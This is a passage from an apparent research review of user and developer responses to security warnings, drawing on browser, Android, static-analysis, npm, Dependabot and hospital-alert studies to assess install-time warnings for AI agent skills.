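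Much of the gain in adherence may come from showing fewer repeat warnings to people who ignore them. Suppose 75 out of 100 people turn back at their first warning. If the other 25 see 33 repeats between them and continue each time, adherence falls from 75% to 56%, the full range in the table, even though nobody has changed their mind. Weinberger and Felt hoped that people who saw fewer needless warnings would take the rest more seriously, but these figures can't separate that effect from the effect of removing repeats. An installer that warns at every update will also record lower adherence than one that warns once, even if developers are equally careful with both.

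Agent tools could copy two other features of Chrome's policy. Chrome applies the stored decision only to the exact certificate the user accepted, which it identifies by a hash, and deletes the decision if the site later presents a valid certificate. The equivalent for a skill would be an approval that lasts only while the skill's contents stay the same.

### Newer data on downloads and insecure sites

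Download warnings are the browser warnings most like install-time warnings, because the user has already chosen something to run. Akhawe and Felt cite a Microsoft employee's report that people clicked through fewer than 5% of Internet Explorer's warnings about malicious downloads. Google (2024) later divided Chrome's download warnings into two levels. A grey triangle marks a "suspicious" file, about which Google is less certain, and a red stop sign marks a "dangerous" one (9to5Google, 2024). Google reported that people bypassed fewer warnings and heeded them faster after the redesign. Because Google also changed the layout, wording and icons, the improvement can't be credited to the two levels alone. Unlike ClawHub's risk levels, Chrome's levels show how sure the scanner is.

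Google (2025) also measured how often people see warnings, in a trial where Chrome by default warned users before opening public websites without an encrypted connection. The median user saw fewer than one warning a week, and 95% of users saw fewer than three. Google planned to turn these warnings on by default for everyone in Chrome 154. The number can stay low partly because Chrome remembers a decision for 15 days and renews it on each visit, according to Chromium's *Adapting your website for Chrome’s “Ask-before-HTTP” warning*, so a regular visitor to a site may see the warning only once. A low count limits fatigue, but it doesn't measure how many people turned back. Someone setting up an agent may also add more tools in one afternoon than most of these users saw warnings in a month.

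### Android's install-time permission screen

Android's old permission screen resembled the consent dialog for an MCP server more than an audit result. It listed the phone features and data an app could use but included no assessment of whether the app was dangerous. It appeared for about 90% of apps. Users saw it after pressing "Download" and could either accept every permission or cancel the installation.

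In *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users online and watched 25 others install apps on their own phones, without telling them the study was about security. Of the 24 whose attention the researchers could judge, four (17%) looked at the list of permissions. Ten knew about the list but didn't look, and three of those volunteered that they used to. The other ten didn't know the list existed. In the online survey, 17.5% said they had looked at permissions the last time they downloaded an app.

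Few people understood the list of permissions. Only 3% of survey respondents answered all three questions about permissions correctly. In the interviews, nine of the 25 participants correctly said whether an app they used could send text messages without their knowledge. Broad headings caused some of the confusion. Under "Services that cost you money", almost as many people thought an app could charge their credit card as knew it could place phone calls. One participant with a little Android programming experience also got the text-message question wrong, because he didn't know whether texting needed its own permission. A list of what a tool may do is hard to interpret without knowing what else could have been listed.

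The reported effect on installations depended heavily on how the researchers asked about it. In the survey, 57% claimed to have rejected an app because of its permissions. When interviewers asked for details, only five of 25 people (20%) could give them, and two of those five had understood few or none of the permissions they were asked to explain. Only two of the 25 had paid attention to the screen, understood it reasonably well and acted on it.

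Far more participants consulted reviews than permissions. Twenty-two of the 25 read them while choosing an app, and six had learned about permissions from user reviews or news articles. Felt and colleagues suggested that a minority of careful readers might protect everyone else by writing about what they found. A skill registry could similarly show comments from developers who had inspected a skill, although attackers can write comments too.

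### After Android began asking at runtime

From version 6.0, Android asked for sensitive permissions one at a time, when an app first needed them. In *Exploring decision making with Android’s runtime permission dialogs using in-context surveys* (2017), Bonné, Peddinti and colleagues followed 157 people in the United States for six weeks and found that they granted 84% of requests. In *A Large Scale Study of User Behavior, Expectations and Engagement* (2021), Cao, Xia and colleagues recorded about 36,000 decisions by 1,719 people in ten countries and regions and found that 16.7% were refusals. The later timing may explain these refusals, but so may the fact that refusing a permission now often meant losing a single feature, whereas under the old system it meant giving up the app.

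People refused 26.9% of the permission requests they hadn't expected when the prompt appeared, compared with 12.2% of those they had. At installation, they were poor at predicting what an app would request, and the app never requested most of the permissions they expected. This supports asking for permission later, when people can see what a program is trying to do. Developers may predict a tool's needs better than phone users can, but they face the same problem with a skill they have never run.

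Cao and colleagues also found that people refused 7.1% of permission requests that came with an explanation from the app and 15.4% of those without one. The first figure may be too low, because some apps explain a permission in their own dialog first, and if the user answers "Not now", the request never reaches Android. The researchers identified 540 such refusals but left them out of the rates. Only 1,804 of the explanations they collected were followed by a recorded decision, so counting each of the 540 as a refused request would raise the rate with an explanation to roughly 28%. An explanation may therefore reassure some people and give others an earlier chance to say no. The app's own developer writes the explanation, just as a skill's author writes the skill's description.

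People often chose narrower access when Android offered it. Android 10 let users share their location with an app only while they were using it, and two-thirds of location grants on phones with that version took this form. Users refused location requests about as often as on older versions, so a count of grants and refusals alone would not have shown the change. About 11% of participants had Android 10, so the sample is fairly small. For 24% of all the grants that Cao and colleagues asked about, people said they would have preferred to give the permission temporarily.

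In the study by Bonné and colleagues, people were comfortable with 90% of the permissions they granted immediately after granting them, so some grants were reluctant from the start. At the end of the six weeks, people were "not at all comfortable" in 29% of cases when asked about data that apps on their phones could already reach. The difference may show that they hadn't realised what they were granting. It doesn't show that they had changed their minds, because the later questions included apps installed before the study and named specific data, such as photos instead of "storage".

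In *I do (not) need that Feature!*, Prange, Knierim and colleagues (2024) monitored the phones of 132 mostly young Europeans for two weeks to see whether people later revoke permissions they have granted. Participants tended to revoke several permissions in one sitting, mainly from apps they rarely used or that didn't need the permission for their main function. Android may have made some of the recorded changes, because newer versions offer one-time permissions and automatically withdraw access from unused apps. A developer tidying up an agent might similarly remove forgotten MCP servers, but would probably leave broad credentials in place for a tool they use daily.

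## Laboratory experiments on habituation and false alarms

Browser telemetry counts the people who continue past a warning, but it rarely records how many similar warnings they had already seen or whether they read this one. In an experiment, researchers can control how many warnings participants see beforehand and measure whether they read the next one. But participants know they are in a study, which affects how much danger they think they are in.

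### Certificate warnings at the bank and the library

In *Crying Wolf* (2009), Sunshine, Egelman and colleagues surveyed more than 400 internet users about certificate warnings and then designed two new ones. They compared these with the warnings in Firefox 2, Firefox 3 and Internet Explorer 7 in a laboratory study of 100 people. Participants saw warnings while looking up a book in a university library's catalogue and while checking their own bank account.

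People should have stopped far more often at the bank than at the library, because an intercepted bank login can be used to steal money, while an intercepted library search reveals little. With the existing warnings, they stopped only slightly more often at the bank. Akhawe and Felt, summarising the study, report that 95% of Firefox 2 users, 60% of Firefox 3 users and 100% of Internet Explorer users continued to the library site, compared with 90%, 55% and 90% at the bank. Firefox 3 required several steps to continue, which may explain its lower rates. The new warnings did better than the old ones overall, but many participants continued past those too.

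Vance, Jenkins and colleagues note in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018) that Sunshine's participants remembered their answers to earlier warnings and repeated them when the risk was different. According to *The Fog of Warnings*, some judged the risk correctly on the library website and then wrongly applied that judgement to the bank's. A developer could easily make the same mistake with skills. Clicking through a "Fail" is reasonable in a container without credentials, but the habit may persist on a machine with production keys.

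Sotirakopoulos, Hawkey and Beznosov repeated the study in 2011 and found that participants adhered poorly to every warning, with no significant differences between designs. The reason is unclear. Vance and colleagues report that Sotirakopoulos and colleagues blamed habituation, while Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013), in *Your Attention Please*, stress that many participants said they had ignored the warning because they were in a laboratory. In the decision rule, these participants thought p was close to zero because they trusted the university to protect them.

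In a banking experiment by Schechter and colleagues (2007), two-thirds of the people playing a role ignored every sign of danger, compared with one-third of those using their own passwords. Absolute click-through rates from a laboratory are therefore a poor guide to what developers will do on their own machines. Comparisons between groups in the same laboratory are more useful, because participants in every group feel equally safe.

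### What happens to attention when a warning repeats

Most early experiments inferred habituation from behaviour. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues at Brigham Young University tried to observe it directly, using brain scans and eye tracking. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, they found a large drop in activity in the brain's visual processing areas the second time people saw a warning, and smaller drops after that. Polymorphic warnings, which change their appearance, held attention better.

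Those results came from single sessions, so Vance and colleagues followed 15 people for five days. Each day, participants lay in a scanner and rated the severity of 40 warnings, each shown four times among pictures of ordinary software. Half the warnings always looked the same, while the rest appeared in four versions, with a symbol, a red background, a jiggle, or a zoom. An eye tracker counted fixations, the moments when the eyes rest on one point.

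The average number of fixations per warning fell from 9.1 on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth. Attention fell within each day and across the week, but more slowly for warnings whose appearance changed. It also recovered a little overnight. On average, people made 0.37 more fixations at the first viewing of a day than at the last viewing of the day before, roughly half the drop over a day's repetitions. The brain scans showed recovery on days two to four but not on day five. Changing a warning's appearance didn't increase the overnight recovery.

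These participants had nothing at stake and saw 160 images of warnings a day, far more than anyone sees at work. People can also look at a warning less and still obey it. An experienced developer, for example, may recognise a "Fail" at a glance and cancel the installation.

### Three weeks of app installations

Vance and colleagues tested behaviour in a second experiment, which is the closest of these studies to installing agent tools. They built an Android app store and asked students to install and rank three apps on their own phones every weekday for three weeks. The students believed the store had no connection with the researchers. Of the 134 who started, 102 took part long enough to be included in the analysis.

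Before each installation, the store listed the app's permissions. Some lists had only harmless ones, such as setting an alarm. Others included one of four worrying permissions invented for the experiment, such as deleting the user's photos or selling their browsing data. Students were told not to install apps with these permissions and that they might lose course credit for reviewing too many of them. They also had to pass a quiz on which permissions to reject, so they didn't need to judge the risk for themselves.

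The 102 students saw an average of 4.74 permission screens per weekday, and roughly a third of these listed a risky permission. For 55 students the screen always looked the same, while for the other 47 its appearance kept changing. At the start, both groups rejected 87% of the risky apps. After three weeks, the group with the unchanging screen rejected 55% and the group with the changing screen rejected 76%.

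The store offered ten apps in each day's category, so a lack of alternatives can't explain the decline. The students also still considered the risky permissions dangerous, rating their concern about them at 6.03 out of 7 in a survey at the end, against 1.97 for the harmless ones. Many of them seem to have known the rule, agreed with it, and installed the app anyway because they no longer looked at the list properly.

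The other possible explanation, which Vance and colleagues acknowledge, is that students stopped believing the warnings because no risky app had harmed them. That can't easily explain the 21-point gap between the two groups, since neither group came to harm. It could explain some or all of the 11-point decline among students whose screen kept changing.

Asking people why they ignored a warning doesn't establish the cause. In a 2012 laboratory study by Krol, Moroz and Sasse, 81% of participants ignored a warning about a download. Vance and colleagues report that 56% of those people later attributed this to their daily exposure to warnings in general. Someone who has stopped noticing warnings could give that answer, and so could someone who notices them but expects another false alarm. It may also be an easy excuse to give a researcher.

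In the app store experiment, a purely visual change preserved much of the students' caution, which is encouraging for a registry. A terminal offers less room for such changes than a phone screen, but an installer can still vary the colour, layout and order of its output. Varying the real warning's appearance may make fake warnings harder to spot, a risk the experiment didn't cover.

### Forcing people to look at the decisive field

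Bravo-Lillo and colleagues tried another approach, drawing attention to the publisher's name, the one piece of information that should decide whether someone installs the software. They asked online workers to review three games. The third game's website displayed what looked like a Windows dialog for installing Microsoft's Silverlight plugin. The dialog named the publisher as "Microsoft Corporation" for some people and "Miicr0s0ft Corporation" for others. In all, 2,277 people reached the dialog, and each saw it only once.

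The researchers tested several ways of emphasising the publisher's name. Some were only visual, while others kept the install button disabled until a few seconds had passed or the person had done something, such as moving the mouse across the name or typing it. A separate experiment with 872 people tested the same designs after heavy repetition. Participants spent about two and a half minutes dismissing dialogs in which one field contained nothing useful. That field then changed to an instruction to press "No" and finish early. The last column of the table shows how many people followed the instruction the first time it appeared.

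| Design | Installed, real publisher | Installed, fake publisher | Installed, fake publisher, and couldn't identify it | Noticed the change after repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dialog | 63% | 61% | 51% | 14% |
| Yellow text on black | 65% | 39% | 32% | 15% |
| Moving highlight and a delay | 60% | 31% | 15% | 59% |
| Mouse swipe across the name | 56% | 36% | 26% | 58% |
| Typing the name | 60% | 32% | 8% | 73% |

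With the standard dialog, the fake name made almost no difference. Most people who installed the fake plugin couldn't pick out its publisher from a list afterwards, so the dialog failed at the attention stage the first time it appeared.

The yellow text worked well for people who had never seen it, but after repetition it was no better than plain text, so testing a warning only once can mislead. Designs that kept people from proceeding right away retained much more of their effect. About six in ten people shown the standard dialog or the yellow text never noticed the instruction.

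Even a warning that gets people's attention may not change their decision. Of the 96 people who had to type the fake publisher's name, 31 still installed the plugin, and 23 of them correctly identified the name afterwards. In pilot tests, people who noticed the error but continued often said their antivirus software would protect them. A developer might feel similarly safe because an agent asks for approval before running commands.

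A second dialog, seen by 573 people, asked for permission to store a cookie or to access every file on the computer. With the standard version, 57% allowed the cookie and 51% allowed access to all files. When people had to type the permission, those figures fell to 23% and 7%, so typing prevented most of the harmless grants as well as the dangerous ones. Each typing group had only about 30 people, and the improvement was statistically significant only when the researchers excluded people who understood the dangerous permission and granted it anyway. Extending another design's delay from five seconds to ten reduced harmless grants about as much as dangerous ones, so a longer wait seems to work by discouraging everyone.

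The extra effort shrinks with practice. People took a median of 37 seconds to complete their first mouse swipe, mostly because they had to learn what to do, but less than five seconds after training.

A year later, *Harder to Ignore?*, by Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, repeated the experiment on repetition and added groups who had seen the dialog only a few times. When the dialog had no attention-drawing design, the share of people who responded to the change fell to a third after heavy repetition. Some of the attention-drawing designs also lost part of their effect, but the two that forced people to interact with the changing text lost none.

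OpenClaw's typed confirmation already uses this idea. Typing the skill's name should help a developer notice a misspelled imitation of a popular skill. But if the name is genuine and the skill sends text to an outside server, typing the name directs attention to the wrong field. The experiments suggest that typing the finding, such as "sends data to an outside server", would work better. Requiring this on every installation would be a nuisance, so it makes more sense for a small number of serious findings.

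### Carry-over from harmless notices

*The Fog of Warnings* found that habituation to harmless notices can carry over to a rare security warning that resembles them. In that 2019 experiment, 600 online workers sorted pictures of Batman into photographs and cartoons. They had ten seconds for each picture and believed that mistakes would reduce their bonus. After each picture, a small box reported their score, and they had to click "continue."

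Each person saw one security message, which seemed to come from an outside website. Half saw it after their first picture, before any score box had appeared. The rest saw it after their fifteenth picture, when they had dismissed 14 score boxes. The messages were copies of Firefox's own, including its request for permission to install a browser add-on, and they varied in how closely they resembled the score box.

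People who had dismissed the score boxes paid less attention to the security message and heeded it less often. To check that people weren't just tired, the researchers showed some of them a picture of a yellow duck instead. They concluded from this comparison that the carry-over came from habituation, not fatigue. The time pressure probably made participants click faster than they would at home, but it applied to everyone.

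A 2025 paper, also called *The Fog of Warnings*, reports two field experiments and a brain-imaging experiment on the same question. It finds that carry-over can happen even when people can consciously tell a warning from an ordinary notification. Making the warning look different or require a different response reduces carry-over. An install-time warning that developers dismiss with the same keypress as every other terminal question has neither advantage.

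### How many warnings a developer sees in a week

Nobody seems to have counted the install-time messages that developers see, so any weekly figure depends on assumptions. The count should include screens that report a Pass, because the students in the app store experiment also became used to screens that listed only harmless permissions. A simple estimate is:

screens per week = new items + (installed items × share updated each week × share of updates that show the screen again)

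A developer with a settled agent who adds one item a week and sees no warnings at updates would see one warning screen a week. A developer who is still building an agent might add six items a week. If this second developer has 40 items installed, a quarter of them change each week, and the installer repeats the screen for each update, the total is 6 + 10 = 16 screens a week.

Vance and colleagues' statistical model gives a rough idea of what these numbers could mean. In the model, a student starts with about an 89% chance of rejecting a risky app (odds of 8 to 1). Each further screen reduces the logarithm of the odds by 0.027 if its appearance stays the same and by 0.012 if it changes. After 71 unchanging screens, the number a typical student saw in three weeks, the chance falls to 54%, close to the 55% the researchers observed. The table applies the same coefficients to the three cases,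 ignoring recovery during breaks and any initial difference between the two designs.

| Case | Screens per week | Screens after four weeks | Adherence, same appearance | Adherence, changing appearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settled agent | 1 | 4 | 88% | 88% |
| Agent under construction | 6 | 24 | 81% | 86% |
| Same agent, screen repeated at updates | 16 | 64 | 59% | 79% |

The starting level comes from students following an explicit rule, so developers could begin much lower. The differences between rows are more informative. Repeating the screen at every update does far more damage than adding a few extra tools. Changing the screen's appearance is hardly worth the effort for a developer who sees it once a week, but could matter a lot for one who sees it 16 times.

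Infrequent warnings probably hold up even better than the table suggests, because users get breaks between them. In the app store experiment, a break of a day or more roughly doubled the odds that a student would reject a risky app, although this result is only just statistically significant. An installer shouldn't drop the warning screen from all updates, since they can add new dangers, but it could repeat the screen only for updates that change a skill's permissions or audit result.

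Developers see false alarms much less often than they see screens. If a scanner flags 5% of items, the developer with six screens a week sees a flag about once every three weeks. Dozens of Pass results could make that developer inattentive long before they see enough false alarms to distrust the scanner. An installer that prints nothing for a Pass would remove most of that repetition.

Rarity alone doesn't guarantee attention, since most people installed the fake Silverlight plugin the first time they saw the standard dialog. Carry-over depends on how many similar notices a developer sees, whatever their source. A developer who answers 20 runtime approval prompts each workday sees 100 a week on top of the one, six or 16 screens in the table. If attention to those prompts declines over a coding session, developers could also pay less attention to an install-time warning that looks like one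 of them.

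## How professionals treat warnings at work: code scanners, dependency alerts and prescribing alerts

Most participants in the laboratory experiments were students or online workers following a researcher's instructions. Programmers and doctors see warnings about their own work, usually know the subject well, and leave records of how they respond. No study of these records randomly assigned install-time warnings, and none concerns agent tools. But the records cover years of real decisions, many made by the kind of people who now install skills and MCP servers.

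### Facebook: from a nightly list to code review

*Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (Distefano et al., 2019) describes two ways the company used Infer, a static analysis tool that looks for bugs by examining code without running it. At first, Infer checked the whole Android codebase every night and produced a list of issues. The Infer team went through the list by hand and assigned 20 to 30 issues to the developers who seemed best able to fix them, but the developers fixed almost none.

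The team then ran Infer whenever a developer submitted a change for code review, where a colleague reads the change before it joins the main code. Infer reported problems as comments on the change, and developers fixed over 70% of them. The analysis was the same as before, and so was its false alarm rate, which the team put at under 20%.

Facebook's developers attributed the difference to the effort of switching tasks. A developer who gets a report about old code has to put the current problem aside and recall a different one, while during review the code is already in mind. A comment on a new change also usually reaches the right person, whereas the developer who introduced an old bug may have left the company. Facebook's *Fix Fast* (2021) adds that an engineer can easily have hundreds of tasks waiting, so an important warning can get lost among trivial ones.

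The two groups of bugs differed, however. The nightly list covered code already in use, while at review Infer normally reported only problems the change had introduced. Old bugs have survived testing and may matter less. In a survey at Google, developers considered 74% of issues flagged during compilation real problems, compared with 21% of those in code already in the codebase. If Facebook's old bugs were similar, about a fifth of the assigned issues deserved a fix, which is still more than developers fixed. Timing therefore probably explains much of the jump, but not necessarily all of it.

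A list of warnings can work when someone is assigned to read it. Zoncolan, Facebook's security scanner, comments on a code change when that type of finding is very reliable. It sends less certain findings to the security engineer on duty and leaves the rest on a list for security engineers to investigate. Over six months, Facebook stopped 211 severe problems at review and found another 122 through the list.

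An install-time warning is well timed by this standard, because the developer is already thinking about the skill and hasn't yet built anything around it. A rating that worsens after installation is more like an entry on the nightly list. If an auditor changes a skill from Pass to Fail, the new label appears on a web page that existing users have little reason to visit. A company's security team could check for such changes on everyone's behalf.

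### Google's limit on unhelpful warnings

Google also began with a list that few people read. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018) reports that in 2006 the company put warnings from FindBugs, a Java bug finder, on a central dashboard. During a special week in 2009, hundreds of engineers reviewed 3,954 of these warnings. They filed bug reports for 44% but fixed only 640 (16%). Many of the others were real bugs that weren't important enough to fix.

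Google then moved FindBugs results to code review, but this attempt failed too. The timing was good, but false alarms made developers lose confidence in the tool, and personal settings meant that colleagues saw different warnings about the same code. Google discontinued it in 2011.

Tricorder, the system that Google built later, allows analysers that report during code review to produce up to 10% "effective false positives". A warning counts as one if the developer takes no positive action after seeing it, even if the bug is real. Each finding has a "Not useful" button, and reviewers can also click "Please fix" to ask the author for a correction. If an analyser's "Not useful" clicks exceed 10% relative to its "Please fix" clicks, the team disables it until its authors improve it. Sadowski and colleagues say the 10% figure was somewhat arbitrary at first but seems to suit developers.

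In January 2018, reviewers clicked "Please fix" more than 5,000 times a day and people clicked "Not useful" about 250 times a day, so roughly 5% of the clicks were negative. These counts leave out anyone who ignored a warning without clicking, so the share of effective false positives could be much higher.

Developers sometimes complained that a check was wrong when the real problem was its wording. One check flagged calls that passed too many arguments to a text-formatting function. About once a week, a developer reported that the check was wrong, and each time the developer had used a placeholder that the function didn't support. The team rewrote the message to say that the function accepted only `%s`, and the complaints stopped. Chrome's new warning text had barely changed behaviour, but Google's developers had a specific misunderstanding that one sentence could correct.

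Google is stricter about messages from the compiler, the program that turns source code into something a computer can run. Its developers ignored compiler warnings, so Google now uses errors, which stop the build. Before enabling a new error, the responsible team finds every existing case in the codebase and sends out fixes. The problem must be easy to understand and fix, and the check must never stop the build when the code is correct. Findings from checks that can't meet this standard appear at code review instead.

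If about 98% of flagged skills were harmless, as in the earlier invented example, skill scanners would struggle to meet even the 10% limit. But Google's definition wouldn't count a warning about a harmless skill as a false alarm if it led the developer to remove an unnecessary password. A registry could add a "Not useful" button and suspend noisy checks, but unlike Google, whose users were all employees, it would have to guard against people who publish malicious skills clicking the button.

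### npm's audit and deprecation messages

Installing a package is the part of ordinary programming most like adding a skill to an AI agent. When a developer installs packages with npm, npm checks them against a database of known vulnerabilities and prints the number it finds. Dan Abramov, a developer of the JavaScript library React, complained in *npm audit: Broken by Design* (2021) that most of these findings are irrelevant to common uses. For example, npm may report that hostile input could freeze a package that runs only on the developer's own machine and reads only the developer's own settings.

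GitHub's Dependabot also alerts a project that uses a vulnerable package whether or not the vulnerability matters there, according to *Reducing Alert Fatigue via AI-Assisted Negotiation* (2025). GitHub began automatically dismissing some false alarms and expected this to reduce npm alerts by about 15%. Skill warnings can be irrelevant too, because a skill's risk depends on what its agent can access.

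npm's deprecation messages are even closer to the notices that skill installers print. A package's maintainers can mark a release as one to avoid, and npm's *deprecating and undeprecating packages or package versions* explains that anyone who installs it then sees their message in the terminal. The installation continues anyway, as it does after OpenClaw's Review notice.

Deprecated releases are widely used despite deprecation messages. Cogo, Oliva and Hassan (2021), in *Deprecation of packages and releases in software ecosystems*, examined data on 976,631 npm packages from May 2019. Only 3.7% of packages had a deprecated release, but 27% of the packages that depended on others used one directly, and 54% used one indirectly, through the dependencies of their dependencies. Half of the direct uses involved 40 releases. The messages for all 40 named a replacement, so a lack of instructions can't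 explain why those releases remained in use.

These figures don't show how many people saw a message and ignored it. npm didn't record when maintainers deprecated a release, so many developers may have chosen it before there was any message. Others saw a message but could do little about it, because a developer can't easily replace a package that another package brings in, and the message doesn't show how far down the chain that package is.

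In *Understanding the Response to Open-Source Dependency Abandonment in the npm Ecosystem*, Miller, Jahanshahi and colleagues (2025) identified widely used packages that maintainers had abandoned between 2015 and 2020, then followed the projects that depended on them. Only 18% of those projects removed the abandoned package. At any given time, a project was 1.58 times as likely to remove a package whose maintainers had announced that they were stopping. The announcements were banners, badges or notes on the package's repository page, not messages during installation. Packages whose maintainers announce their departure may also be easier to replace, which could explain part of the difference.

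In interviews for *Designing Abandabot*, 22 open-source maintainers said that whether a package's abandonment matters depends on how deeply their project relies on it, whether alternatives exist, how important its function is, and what outside pressures they face. This fits the prediction that developers heed warnings more often when switching is easy, although the evidence is maintainers' own accounts rather than observations of their behavior.

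### Dependabot: a warning with the fix attached

Besides sending alerts, Dependabot can open pull requests, which are proposed changes that a maintainer merges or closes. Its security updates are pull requests that replace a vulnerable package with a safe version. Projects can also configure version updates, which propose new releases whether or not they fix a vulnerability.

Developers don't always accept a fix that comes with an alert. *Automating Dependency Updates in Practice* (He, He and colleagues, 2022) summarises earlier research in which maintainers merged only 32% of pull requests from Greenkeeper, an older bot. Developers feared that its updates would break their code, and many were tired of its notifications.

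Dependabot has done better. *On the Use of Dependabot Security Pull Requests* (Alfadel, Costa and colleagues, 2021) studied its preview version, and *Securing Dependencies* (Mohayeji, Agaronian and colleagues, 2025) studied the version built into GitHub. *Understanding Maintenance and Support in a Community-Driven Scientific Workflow Ecosystem* (2026) covers Galaxy, and *Maintenance and Support in Community-Driven Scientific Pipeline Ecosystems* (2026) covers nf-core, both communities that write scientific software.

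| Study | Projects | Type of pull request | Share merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alfadel and colleagues | 2,904 JavaScript projects | Security | 65% |
| He and colleagues | 1,823 active projects | Security | 75% |
| Mohayeji and colleagues | 978 JavaScript projects | Security | 57% |
| Galaxy paper | Galaxy community | All from Dependabot | 69% |
| nf-core paper | nf-core community | All from Dependabot | 72% |

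The differences partly reflect which projects the researchers chose. The study by He and colleagues included only projects that had already merged at least ten Dependabot pull requests, which probably raised its figure. At nf-core, maintainers merged 98% of pull requests from Renovate, a competing bot, and 97% of those from people, so they don't object to automated updates in general.

Merge rates also understate how often developers respond. Mohayeji and colleagues traced 4,978 vulnerabilities flagged by Dependabot. Maintainers fixed 53% by merging its pull request and another 30% by hand, leaving 16% unfixed. In 220 of the 1,507 manual fixes, the developer chose the version Dependabot had suggested even though a newer one existed, which suggests that the pull request had influenced them. Counting only merges would misclassify every manual fix as an ignored warning, a weakness shared by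 click-through rates.

Maintainers merged about half of the successful pull requests with ready-made fixes within a day, while half of the manual fixes took at least a month and a half. People may do the more difficult updates by hand, so the attached fix may not explain the whole difference. Low-severity vulnerabilities were 2.3 times as likely as critical ones to remain after a year.

Maintainers rarely gave a reason for rejecting an update or for fixing the problem themselves. Among 213 cases with a stated reason, 32% involved how the project was run, most often because development took place on another platform. Another 28% concerned compatibility, such as an update that would break existing code, and 18% concerned whether or how the project used the package. Maintainers expressed dissatisfaction with the bot in only 9% of cases, but in 11 cases developers had deleted the files that list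 exact package versions in order to stop future alerts.

Developers report giving security work higher priority than project records suggest. In a survey by He and colleagues, 73% of developers agreed that they prioritized Dependabot pull requests that fixed vulnerabilities. Yet those pull requests took an average of 3.5 days to merge in projects with version updates configured and 8.2 days in projects without, compared with 1.8 days for routine updates. One developer wanted the bot to ignore vulnerabilities in packages that never reach the finished product.

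The most recent evidence suggests that routine matters more than the warning. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (Hasan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,677 cases in which a Java project adopted a release that fixed a vulnerability.

| Dependabot at the time of the fix | Cases | Median delay after the fixed release | Still waiting after 90 days |
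|---|---|---|---|
| No sign of use | 993 | 110.6 days | 53% |
| Security updates | 542 | 73.2 days | 47% |
| Version updates configured | 142 | 10.4 days | 31% |

In a sample of 171 pull requests and related discussions, only 12 mentioned the vulnerability. Most projects got the fix through an ordinary update, often with no sign that the maintainers knew about the vulnerability. Projects that configure version updates may be better run in general, which would explain some of their speed. The data include an adoption date for only 4% of the exposed cases, so the delays describe only projects that eventually updated. Many others may never have done so.

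Counting merged pull requests can mislead in the other direction. Hasan and colleagues found no linked pull request or discussion for 42% of the adoptions. In their sample, projects adopted updates proposed by bots after a median of 9 days, compared with 89 days for those proposed by developers. Studies limited to bot updates therefore cover mostly the fastest fixes.

Agent tools can't simply copy Dependabot, because a vulnerable package often has a safe newer version, while a skill that sends private text to its author may have none. Automatic updates could even deliver the attack if a skill gets a new owner. A registry could instead offer a pull request that pins the skill to reviewed contents, replaces it with a comparable one, or removes a permission it doesn't need.

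### Prescribing alerts in hospitals

Doctors have even more training in the relevant risks, and in many hospitals they override most alerts. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Van der Sijs et al., 2006) reviewed earlier studies of software that checks prescriptions and found override rates between 49% and 96%. Many overrides may be sensible. A doctor may already know about a drug interaction and plan to monitor the patient, much as a developer may already have put the agent in a container.

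Separating severe alerts from the rest seems to increase compliance. *Tiering Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates* (Paterno and colleagues, 2009) compared 71,350 alerts at two academic medical centres that used the same service to detect interactions. One centre displayed alerts differently according to severity and stopped the order for the most severe, while the other did not distinguish alerts by severity.

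| Alerts that doctors complied with | Tiered | Untiered |
|---|---|---|
| Most severe | 100% | 34% |
| Moderately severe | 29% | 10% |
| All | 29% | 10% |

The 100% figure mainly shows that the stop worked, since doctors couldn't continue with the order. The result for moderate alerts is more interesting, because doctors at both centres could override those. Clearer levels may have made the alerts more credible, but the two centres may also have differed in other ways. Compliance also doesn't show that patients were better off.

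The hospital results suggest that a registry should reserve its firmest response for a small group of serious findings, and that it shouldn't expect developers to heed most other warnings, even when their severity levels are clear. OpenClaw already does something like this with its mix of blocks and printed notices, while skills.sh lets developers install even a skill marked Fail.

### What agent-tool warnings have and lack

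The warnings that professionals acted on tended to be well timed, come with a ready fix, include few false alarms, and have some downside to overriding them. At Google, part of that downside is social, because reviewers usually withhold approval until the author has dealt with the comments. Warnings in agent tools only partly have these features.

| Feature | In current install-time warnings | A possible addition |
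|---|---|---|
| Good timing | Present for the decision to install, but developers often set credentials and permissions at another time | Show the findings again when the agent gets a new credential |
| A ready fix | Mostly missing, since the usual choice is to continue or cancel | Offer a similar skill, narrower permissions or installation in a container |
| Few false alarms | Depends on the scanner and on how the developer uses the skill | Withdraw checks that rarely lead to any change |
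| A cost to overriding | Usually one keypress or none, except under OpenClaw's stricter policies | Require a colleague's approval for serious findings |

During code review, a bot could post the installer's audit results on the pull request that adds a skill to a shared project. A colleague would then see them before the skill reached everyone else and could ask for a safer configuration. This wouldn't help people who work alone or install skills only on their own machines.

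The workplace records can't show which feature a registry should add first, because companies often changed several at once. When Facebook moved its warnings to code review, the timing improved, the findings became more relevant and a human reviewer was involved. Separating these effects would take random assignment. Researchers have used it to test cryptography warnings on developers writing code, but none of these workplace studies did.

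## Experiments on developers and coding agents choosing what to use or install

The randomised experiments on cryptography warnings show how well a warning can work on developers under favourable conditions. Experiments with agent tools are newer and mostly test whether people and coding agents recognise a bad choice without a warning. Some also show what happens when only a coding agent reads the warning.

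### A warning built into a cryptography library

Weak encryption is hard to notice because the program runs normally and the output looks scrambled either way. In *Developers Deserve Security Warnings, Too* (2018), Gorski, Lo Iacono and colleagues added a warning to PyCrypto, a popular Python encryption library. They randomly assigned developers to use the ordinary library or the version with the warning, and asked them to create and store a key and encrypt a text. Participants were told the code was for an app used by volunteers who collect sensitive information in dangerous places, which gave them a reason to think about security.

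The warning appeared in the console after a participant ran code that worked but used a weak option. It identified the option and the line of code, explained the danger to the data, and offered a few lines of secure code as a replacement. It also included links to guidelines and instructions for turning the warning off.

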